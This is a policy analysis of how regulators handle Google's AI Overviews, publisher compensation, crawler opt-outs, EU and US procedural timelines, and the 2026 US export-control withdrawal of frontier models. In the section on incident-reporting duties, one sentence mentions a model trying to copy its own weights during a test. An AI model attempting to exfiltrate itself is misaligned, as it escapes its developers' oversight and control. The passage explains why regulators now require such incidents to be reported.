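Total traffic has fallen by more than that. Visits from Google to publishers had fallen 33% worldwide, according to Reuters Institute research reported by Verfassungsblog. AI Overviews have spread since Pew's study and may explain much of the difference, but Google also changes its ranking, and some readers have moved to chatbots or video. Friedmann collects estimates ranging from a 15% fall in click-through rates to losses of 30% to 90% at ten technology publications. One site owner in the collection reported losing 90% of search traffic in a day in March 2024, two months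 before Google launched AI Overviews.

The same institute's figure of 43%, by contrast, is the further fall that publishers expect over the next three years, and those negotiating for compensation have reason to expect the worst. Google said in 2025 that its total clicks to websites were roughly stable, but it also has a stake in the question and published no data that outsiders could check.

### Paying for news

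Governments had already tried to make search engines and social networks pay publishers. Their laws concerned short previews and links, which take much less from publishers than an AI model's full answer does.

| Law | What the platforms did | What publishers got |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2013: publishers may charge for excerpts | Google removed previews for publishers that refused a free licence | Axel Springer gave in after two weeks |
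| Spain, 2014: news aggregators must pay, and publishers cannot waive the fee | Google closed Google News there until 2022 | No fee from Google News, and fewer visits |
| France, 2019: publishers receive the EU's new press right | Google asked for free licences until the competition authority ordered it to negotiate | Paid agreements |
| Australia, 2021: the government may force platforms into arbitration | Facebook blocked news for about a week, then it and Google made deals | Reportedly more than A$200 million a year, until Meta stopped renewing in 2024 |
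| Canada, 2023: platforms must reach agreements or win an exemption | Meta blocked news, and Google negotiated an exemption | C$100 million a year from Google |

A right to refuse did little by itself. When Axel Springer lost its previews, its visits from Google's search results fell by about 40%, and it gave in. Spain tried to keep publishers from giving in by making the fee compulsory, which gave Google a reason to close Google News there. The economists Susan Athey, Markus Mobius and Jeno Pal found that the closure cut visits to Spanish publishers by about 10%, mostly at small ones.

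Article 15 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive gives press publishers rights over the online use of their articles for two years, but excludes links and "very short extracts". Two respondents to the CMA's consultation argued that Google's bargaining power had undermined this right, and wanted compulsory licensing instead. Events in France support their point about bargaining power, but not their case for compulsory licensing. French publishers got proper negotiations only after the competition authority intervened, and the authority fined Google €500 million in 2021 for not negotiating in good faith.

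The platforms paid for news where leaving the market would have cost them more. News matters to a search engine because people notice when it cannot answer questions about current events. News mattered little to Facebook, so Meta could leave Canada's news market without losing much.

A model developer can usually do without any one newspaper's archive, which makes almost no difference to a model that learns from trillions of words. But answers about today's events need current reporting, which gives publishers more to sell. OpenAI has licensed material from the Associated Press, Axel Springer and News Corp, among others. News Corp's 2024 agreement was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, or about two-thirds as much per year as Google pays the whole Canadian news industry.

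Developers made these deals to get the material and avoid lawsuits, not because of a news-payment law. The money has gone mostly to large publishers that could afford to sue, whereas Canada's scheme divides Google's payment among outlets according to how many journalists they employ. If AI licensing remains voluntary, small newspapers will probably receive little from it.

### Leaving the answers without leaving search

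A publisher can block OpenAI's training crawler without disappearing from Google. Blocking Google is harder because one crawler, Googlebot, collects pages for both its search results and its AI Overviews. Google has offered a control called Google-Extended since 2023, but it covers only Gemini and other products outside search. A publisher had to give up the ordinary preview beneath its link to keep an article out of AI Overviews. Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, sued Google in September 2025, alleging that the company coerces publishers into supplying its AI systems.

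The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation that December. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff, the Commission is concerned that Google may have used publishers' work without appropriate payment and let them refuse only if they gave up Google Search. The Commission is also examining whether Google gave itself privileged access to that material, putting rival developers at a disadvantage, according to a copy of its press release on the Dutch site 1848.

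The UK acted sooner. On 3 June 2026 the CMA ordered Google to let publishers withhold their pages from its AI features without ranking lower in search. The control covers grounding, training and fine-tuning, which adjusts a trained model using further examples. Publishers can use it for a single page or a whole folder, so a newspaper could withhold its investigations but not its weather reports. Google must also label sources clearly and tell publishers how often people saw and clicked their pages in AI answers. It has nine months to make all the changes, according to the CMA.

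The CMA refused several requests from publishers. It did not require separate switches for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google may keep what its models have already learned, and may still use withheld pages that turn up in open datasets. Some publishers wanted Google to run a separate crawler for AI, as OpenAI does, so they could see who was collecting what. The CMA accepted that this would work but found it would cost more, because Googlebot makes about half of all web crawls and even small costs per site add up.

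Google announced on the day of the order that it would offer the opt-out worldwide (Stan, 2026, *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*). The Commission was not satisfied that this ended the matter, and in July it sent publishers a questionnaire asking whether they would use the opt-out and what would persuade them to (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*).

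Publishers have good reason to hesitate before opting out. If one newspaper leaves, Google can write the same answer from a rival's report and still place it above the newspaper's link. Pew's figures suggest the newspaper would lose few clicks by leaving but also regain few. Opting out helps only if enough publishers leave that Google cannot write a good answer, or if the newspaper has a story nobody else has. Publishers who agreed to leave together might themselves break competition law.

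Regulators are therefore moving from publishers' right to refuse the use of their content towards the price of using it. In August a French press association asked the country's competition authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). Turkey's interim order of 8 October requires Google to let news sites leave its AI features but stay in search, and sets terms on non-discrimination and payment based on value (Rijo, 2026, *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews*). The CMA has not imposed payment terms but has kept the option to do so.

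Five French publishers' groups complained to the Commission in October. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, notes that their public statement contains no traffic figures. The lack of figures weakens the statement as evidence, although the complaint itself may contain them.

### Successors to robots.txt

A robots.txt file controls which crawlers may visit a page, but not what their operators may do with it. Several groups have tried to add such limits. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the internet's technical standards, set up a working group in 2025 to agree on machine-readable signals about whether pages may be used for purposes such as AI training. Really Simple Licensing, a standard that Reddit and Yahoo backed that year, lets a site attach a price or a licence to its pages. Cloudflare, which handles traffic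 for millions of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and testing a system that charges crawlers for each visit.

Unlike the other two approaches, Cloudflare's can block crawlers. It works against crawlers that identify themselves but not against those that pose as ordinary browsers, and it does not recover copies that other sites have already made.

Machine-readable opt-outs have more legal force in the EU than in the United States. The 2019 copyright directive allows commercial text and data mining unless the copyright owner has reserved that right in an appropriate way, such as through a machine-readable notice. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting those notices. American publishers must mostly use contracts or lawsuits to get a similar opt-out.

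### What would settle the terms

An American appeals ruling on a generative model would do the most to set licensing prices. If the judges accept Chhabria's argument that a model can harm authors by flooding the market with competing works, developers will probably have to license books and journalism for training. If they follow Alsup, a developer can buy one copy of each book and train on it, and licensing money will go mainly to publishers whose fresh material is used to ground answers. Judges are more likely to follow Alsup when a model does not reproduce its sources, because courts have rarely counted competition from non-infringing works as harm.

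Google launched AI Overviews in France on 22 July 2026, more than a year after Germany and Spain, so comparing the three countries can provide better evidence on traffic than any study so far. If French news sites lose clearly more Google visits over the following year than German and Spanish ones, the summaries are a likely cause, and regulators could use the difference to calculate payment.

The Commission will more likely than not end its investigation by making an opt-out binding throughout the EU, without setting a price. France is the most likely country to order negotiations over payment for AI answers, because its authority has ordered payment negotiations before. In 2024 it fined Google another €250 million, partly for training its chatbot on publishers' articles without telling them. If no European authority has ordered negotiations over AI answers by the end of 2028, publishers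 will be able to opt out but will lack the power to secure payment if they don't.

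## How fast did regulators act, and through which institutions?

How long regulators usually take will partly determine whether a European authority orders payment talks over AI answers by the end of 2028. They were slow to act on search. Foundem, a British price-comparison site, complained to the European Commission in November 2009 that Google was pushing rivals down its results, and the last appeal ended almost 15 years later. Legislators have moved faster on AI since ChatGPT's release, mostly because they wrote new rules instead of leaving regulators to bring cases under old ones.

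### The dates side by side

For search, the count below starts with the first complaint, lawsuit or official objection. For AI, it starts with ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.

| Rule or case | Start | Decision or enactment | In force | Last court ruling | Months from start to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Shopping | November 2009 | June 2017 | September 2017 | September 2024 | 94 |
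| US search case | October 2020 | August 2024 | December 2025 | Appeal pending | 62 |
| Delisting | March 2010 | July 2010 | May 2014 | May 2014 | 50 |
| DMA data sharing | December 2023 | July 2026 | January 2027 | Appeal pending | 37 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | November 2022 | June 2024 | August 2025 | None | 32 |
| California SB 53 | November 2022 | September 2025 | January 2026 | None | 37 |
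| New York RAISE Act | November 2022 | December 2025 | January 2027 | None | 49 |
| Illinois SB 315 | November 2022 | July 2026 | January 2027 | None | 49 |
| ChatGPT designation | November 2022 | August 2026 | January 2027 | None | 49 |

The search rules took 37 to 94 months to take effect, and the AI rules took 32 to 49. Court challenges explain some of the longest waits. Spain's data protection authority ruled on Mario Costeja González's request to delist an old newspaper notice in less than five months, but Google's challenge took almost four years. In the US case, Google asked in January 2026 to pause the judgment during its appeal, Bloomberg Law reported.

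An appeal to the EU courts does not normally suspend a decision. In 2017, Google had 90 days to change its shopping results or face penalties of up to 5% of Alphabet's average daily turnover, according to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2017). The seven years of appeals that followed delayed certainty about the law more than they delayed the remedy.

### Why some rules took effect sooner

The Commission has investigated Google twice for favouring its own services in search results. The first investigation, under antitrust law, took 79 months, from November 2010 to June 2017. The second, under the DMA, took 28 months, from 25 March 2024 to the fine of 23 July 2026, which is more than twice the DMA's 12-month target.

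In the antitrust case, the Commission had to define markets, prove that Google dominated them, and show that its conduct was likely to harm competition. The EU's General Court threw out part of the decision in 2021 because the Commission had not proved even a potential effect on the market for general search, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024). Under the DMA, the Commission had to show only that a gatekeeper had broken a listed rule.

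Csiszár (2025) recounts in *Google 15 Years On* how politics also slowed the antitrust case. He is a former director in the Commission's competition department and now advises Brunswick, a firm that may support Google in American litigation. In May 2012 the competition commissioner, Joaquín Almunia, set out four concerns and gave Google "a matter of weeks" to offer remedies. The talks lasted more than two years. They produced a tentative settlement in February 2014, which collapsed under criticism from complainants and politicians. Almunia's successor, Margrethe Vestager, reviewed the case from the beginning and narrowed the charges to shopping.

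One of the concerns she left out was Google's copying of other sites' content. The Commission returned to a version of it in December 2025, 13 years after Almunia's warning, when it began investigating how Google uses publishers' pages for AI Overviews.

A legal deadline prevented a similar delay over search data. The DMA gave the Commission six months from the opening of formal proceedings on 27 January 2026 to specify how Google must share its data. In May, Alphabet asked the Commission to leave anonymisation out of the proceedings. In June, it proposed taking 60 days to develop a new method and 30 more to test it. The Commission refused because the law allowed no extension, according to PPC Land's report on the published decision.

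The deadline did not apply to the two years before the proceedings opened. The Commission first told Alphabet in December 2023 that its plan needed improvement, and sent 12 requests for information over the next two years. In March 2025 it asked for one week of Irish search data to test Google's anonymisation method. Google supplied the data in July, but the Commission found inconsistencies, and Google sent a replacement in September. At a workshop in July 2025, rivals including the search engine DuckDuckGo complained that the method left them almost nothing useful, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Rolling with the Punches*.

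The EU regulated AI quickly partly because it already had a bill. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release, and legislators added duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations. Since 2 August 2025, developers have had to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. For models on the market before 2 August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

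The EU's AI Act took 51 months from proposal to the first duties on model developers, compared with 39 months for its latest competition law, the DMA, from proposal to the date when Google had to comply.

American states chose lighter duties for AI developers after a heavier bill failed in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that 2024 bill, which would have required safety measures before training and allowed the state to sue over catastrophic harm. A year later he signed SB 53, a bill Anthropic supported that mainly requires disclosure. Legislators can pass a rule quickly when part of the industry accepts it. By contrast, Google has fought most of the search orders in court.

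### What the dates cannot show

The choice of starting point changes the result. The table counts from the beginning for ChatGPT but from a complaint for search. Counting from Google's incorporation in September 1998 would put the Shopping decision almost 19 years after the start. Counting from a complaint for ChatGPT would make AI regulation look slower. Lukasz Olejnik complained about ChatGPT's false biography of him in August 2023, and regulators still have not settled how to handle such requests.

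The end points also differ, because each search case ended, or will end, with Google having to change its business after a dispute, while the state AI laws mostly require developers to write documents and send reports. No court has ruled on a challenge to any of the duties in the table. An accurate comparison would need a case in which a frontier developer refused to comply.

A rule can also be in force without working. Google's duty to share search data under the DMA took effect in March 2024, and a table made then would have made the DMA look like a quick success, but the data went on to attract only one licensee. The AI Act's duties are now at about the stage the DMA's had reached in 2024, so the 32 months in the table may likewise make the Act look more successful than it turns out to be.

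### Courts first, and Europe before Washington

Judges often settled questions about search before legislators did. The EU Court of Justice recognised a right to delisting in 2014, four years before the GDPR's written right to erasure applied. Judges also decided the legal status of snippets, thumbnails and autocomplete. The main exceptions were the safe harbours that the US Congress passed in 1996 and 1998, before Google had many users.

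Courts have again acted first on false statements and copying by AI models. Judges in Munich, Georgia and Philadelphia have ruled, while Congress has passed no law on either subject. Courts will probably keep acting first wherever a harm has an identifiable victim. But only legislators and agencies can act before a catastrophe, because nobody can sue over an AI-assisted epidemic that has not happened.

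Europe also tended to act before Washington. *Google 15 Years On* (Copenhagen Business School, 2025) reports that the Federal Trade Commission and a German court both examined Google's conduct in 2013 and that neither found an infringement. Apart from a Russian decision, the Shopping ruling was the first against Google. The US government sued three years later, over different conduct.

The EU was again first to pass a statute, this time on AI models, and Congress still has none. But the US was first to force a frontier developer to take a model off the market. The Commerce Department did this on 12 June 2026 using export controls, seven weeks before the Commission could fine any model developer under the AI Act. Export controls are a national security power and require no finding about competition or consumers. Europe will probably continue to lead on competition and privacy, but its record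 in search is a poor guide to who will act first on security.

### Companies that apply the law to themselves

Governments have repeatedly let search companies apply the rules first and checked the results later. Google decides delisting requests, and it designed the first search data programme and the choice screens on Android phones. Flaws in a company's design can take a long time to correct. The Commission needed more than two years and outside experts to establish that Google's data programme did not work and to specify a new design.

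Two state AI laws, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, divide the work in the same way by requiring large developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks. The state can punish a developer that publishes nothing or breaks its own promises, but a developer can easily comply with a vague framework. Google's data programme suggests that developers will first offer frameworks that commit them to little, and that regulators will need technical staff to raise useful objections.

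Courts and regulators have turned to outside monitors. Judge Mehta's judgment in the US search case sets up a committee of technical experts to help check Google's compliance. In Europe, independent auditors will check the companies that receive Google's data, and the European Commission can order extra audits if it suspects a breach.

Audit requirements already extend to AI developers. OpenAI will need a yearly audit as the provider of a designated search engine, and Illinois will require audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The auditor of a search data licensee can work through a list of safeguards, such as whether the company keeps the data separate from its other records, but there is no comparable list for judging whether a model could help someone attack a power grid.

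Size thresholds are also likely to remain, though AI laws measure revenue or computing power, whereas EU search law counts users. The RAISE Act applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A threshold based on computing power becomes outdated faster than one based on users, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing.

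### Alphabet's campaign against the data order

When the Commission opened a public consultation on its data-sharing plan in April 2026, Alphabet contacted more than 60 outside parties, including privacy academics, think tanks, advertisers, publishers and consumer groups, asking them to respond and sometimes to pass on Alphabet's views. According to PPC Land, the Commission described the campaign in its final decision, drawing on answers Alphabet gave to Commission questions.

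A one-page infographic went to at least 15 recipients. It included a code linking to the consultation, a warning that Google would have to release the data "in the wild", and a description of the Commission's anonymisation method as "name scrubbing". The Commission called this material distorted because only audited search engines bound by contract would receive the data.

At least 30 of the people and groups that Alphabet contacted then wrote to the Commission, most with similar views. The consultation drew just over 140 contributions, so these may have made up about a fifth. Some respondents showed Alphabet their drafts first, and in one reply Alphabet said its European legal team had confirmed that "everything is good and accurate". At least 18 had a recent link with the company, such as funding, membership or employment. Alphabet confirmed that it had paid several respondents for taking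 part.

Alphabet objected that the consultation was unfair because the Commission had relied on "self-interested third parties" and asked leading questions. The first point has some force, since the respondents included search companies that stood to gain a lot from the data. The Commission replied that respondents were free to rate any type of data as unimportant, and that several had done so. It also said it had judged every submission on its merits, including those from people connected with Alphabet.

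The Commission is a party to the court case over this decision, so it has reason to make the campaign look bad. However, the most damaging fact, the payments, comes from Alphabet. Asking allies to respond to a consultation is ordinary lobbying, but paying them is worse because officials assume that a letter from an academic or a consumer group gives an independent opinion.

Alphabet gained more from its technical arguments than from the campaign. The Commission credited Alphabet's comments for a minimum seven-day delay before rivals receive the data. It also dropped a planned requirement for direct access through a programming interface, which Alphabet had opposed. Google scientist Sergei Vassilvitskii had written to Brussels about the company's two-hour re-identification test, according to The Next Web's *Google’s top differential-privacy scientist tells the EU its data-sharing plan*. The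 Commission kept its approach but revised the measures and published an expert's tests.

Google appealed the EU's data-sharing order in September 2026. Oliver Bethell, its senior director for competition, said that sharing people's queries without adequate safeguards would cause "irreversible harm to user privacy", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reports that Google also challenged the order to open Android to rival assistants, arguing that Android is already open.

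Google asked the General Court to suspend the data order until the court rules, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). EU judges normally grant a suspension only if the applicant itself would suffer serious and irreparable harm. Google's main argument concerns harm to its users, so the request will probably fail unless Google can show that a leak would do lasting damage to the company. If the request succeeded, rivals might not get the data before 2028.

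AI developers already have reasons to campaign in the same way. When regulators write detailed technical rules, the company knows its system better than anyone else and can use that knowledge to correct mistakes or cause delay. Regulators could reduce the problem by making everyone who responds to a consultation disclose payments from affected companies.

### Pressure from the US government

Years ago, members of Congress whom Google had funded took its side in the EU antitrust case, according to IBTimes UK's *Google-funded US congress members enlisted to fight search giant's EU monopoly case*. Now the US government itself is applying pressure. By February 2026 it was preparing an investigation under Section 301, a law that allows tariffs in response to unfair trade practices, according to Verfassungsblog. It had also imposed visa bans on Europeans involved in regulating technology companies,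 including former EU commissioner Thierry Breton.

Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi see a weakness in the EU's design because the European Commission both conducts trade diplomacy and enforces the DSA against the largest services, so a trade dispute can influence an enforcement decision. They cite the think tank Bruegel's argument that reducing fines would be pointless because Washington could use any fine as a pretext for retaliation.

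The Commission continued to act over the following six months, ordering Google to share data, fining the company and designating ChatGPT. But the fine for favouring its own search services was €460 million, about 0.1% of Alphabet's annual revenue, compared with nearly 3% in the Shopping case. Part of the difference is that the earlier fine covered up to nine years of conduct. The rest is consistent with the Commission trying to enforce the law without provoking tariffs, but also with a policy of fining mildly under a new law.

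The length of EU procedures may matter more than the size of fines. DSA investigations typically take 18 to 24 months. If the Commission opened one into ChatGPT in early 2027, it would probably reach a decision between mid-2028 and early 2029, near the end of President Trump's term. The Commission could therefore open a case under his administration and delay any penalty until the next one.

### Duties that American search law never included

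No American law has required Google to publish a plan for preventing disasters, report a dangerous search result to the government or hire an auditor to examine its ranking. The EU began requiring risk assessments and audits of large search engines only in 2023, and these cover harms to society that are already visible, such as election misinformation.

Three states now require such steps for frontier AI. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York will give them 72 hours, the same deadline the GDPR sets for reporting data breaches, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

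These duties resemble data breach law more than search law, and for good reason. Someone who finds a defamatory search result can complain about it, so the government does not need Google to report it, but outsiders may never learn that a model tried to copy its own weights during a test. Legislators in other states will therefore probably copy the reporting rules, whatever happens to search law.

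### US government access before release

The US government now examines some frontier models before the public can use them. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

The government then showed it could compel a developer anyway. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models, then allowed them back on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that developers now face a licensing system in practice, because a company that has seen a competitor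 forced to withdraw its models is unlikely to treat a voluntary request as optional.

Google changes its search ranking systems constantly, and no government has asked to approve a change first. The European Commission took about seven years to make Google change one part of its results page, while the Commerce Department took three days to remove two AI models.

The difference in speed comes largely from procedure. Before ordering Google to share data, the Commission had to publish its plan, consult the public and give Google access to its evidence. It then published its reasons at length. The current export control law, which Congress wrote in 2018, exempts most decisions from the usual public comment and court review requirements. As of early November 2026, the administration was also refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration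 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

Speed is valuable if a released model can help attackers within days. But if the government doesn't publish its reasons for suspending a model, neither Anthropic's competitors nor the public can tell what a model must do to be allowed on the market, and an official could use the power to punish a company for its politics. The proposed FRONTIER Act would limit when, and for how long, the government could suspend a model. If Congress passes a frontier AI law, it will more likely than not adopt such limits, because both the developers and their critics have reason to want written rules.
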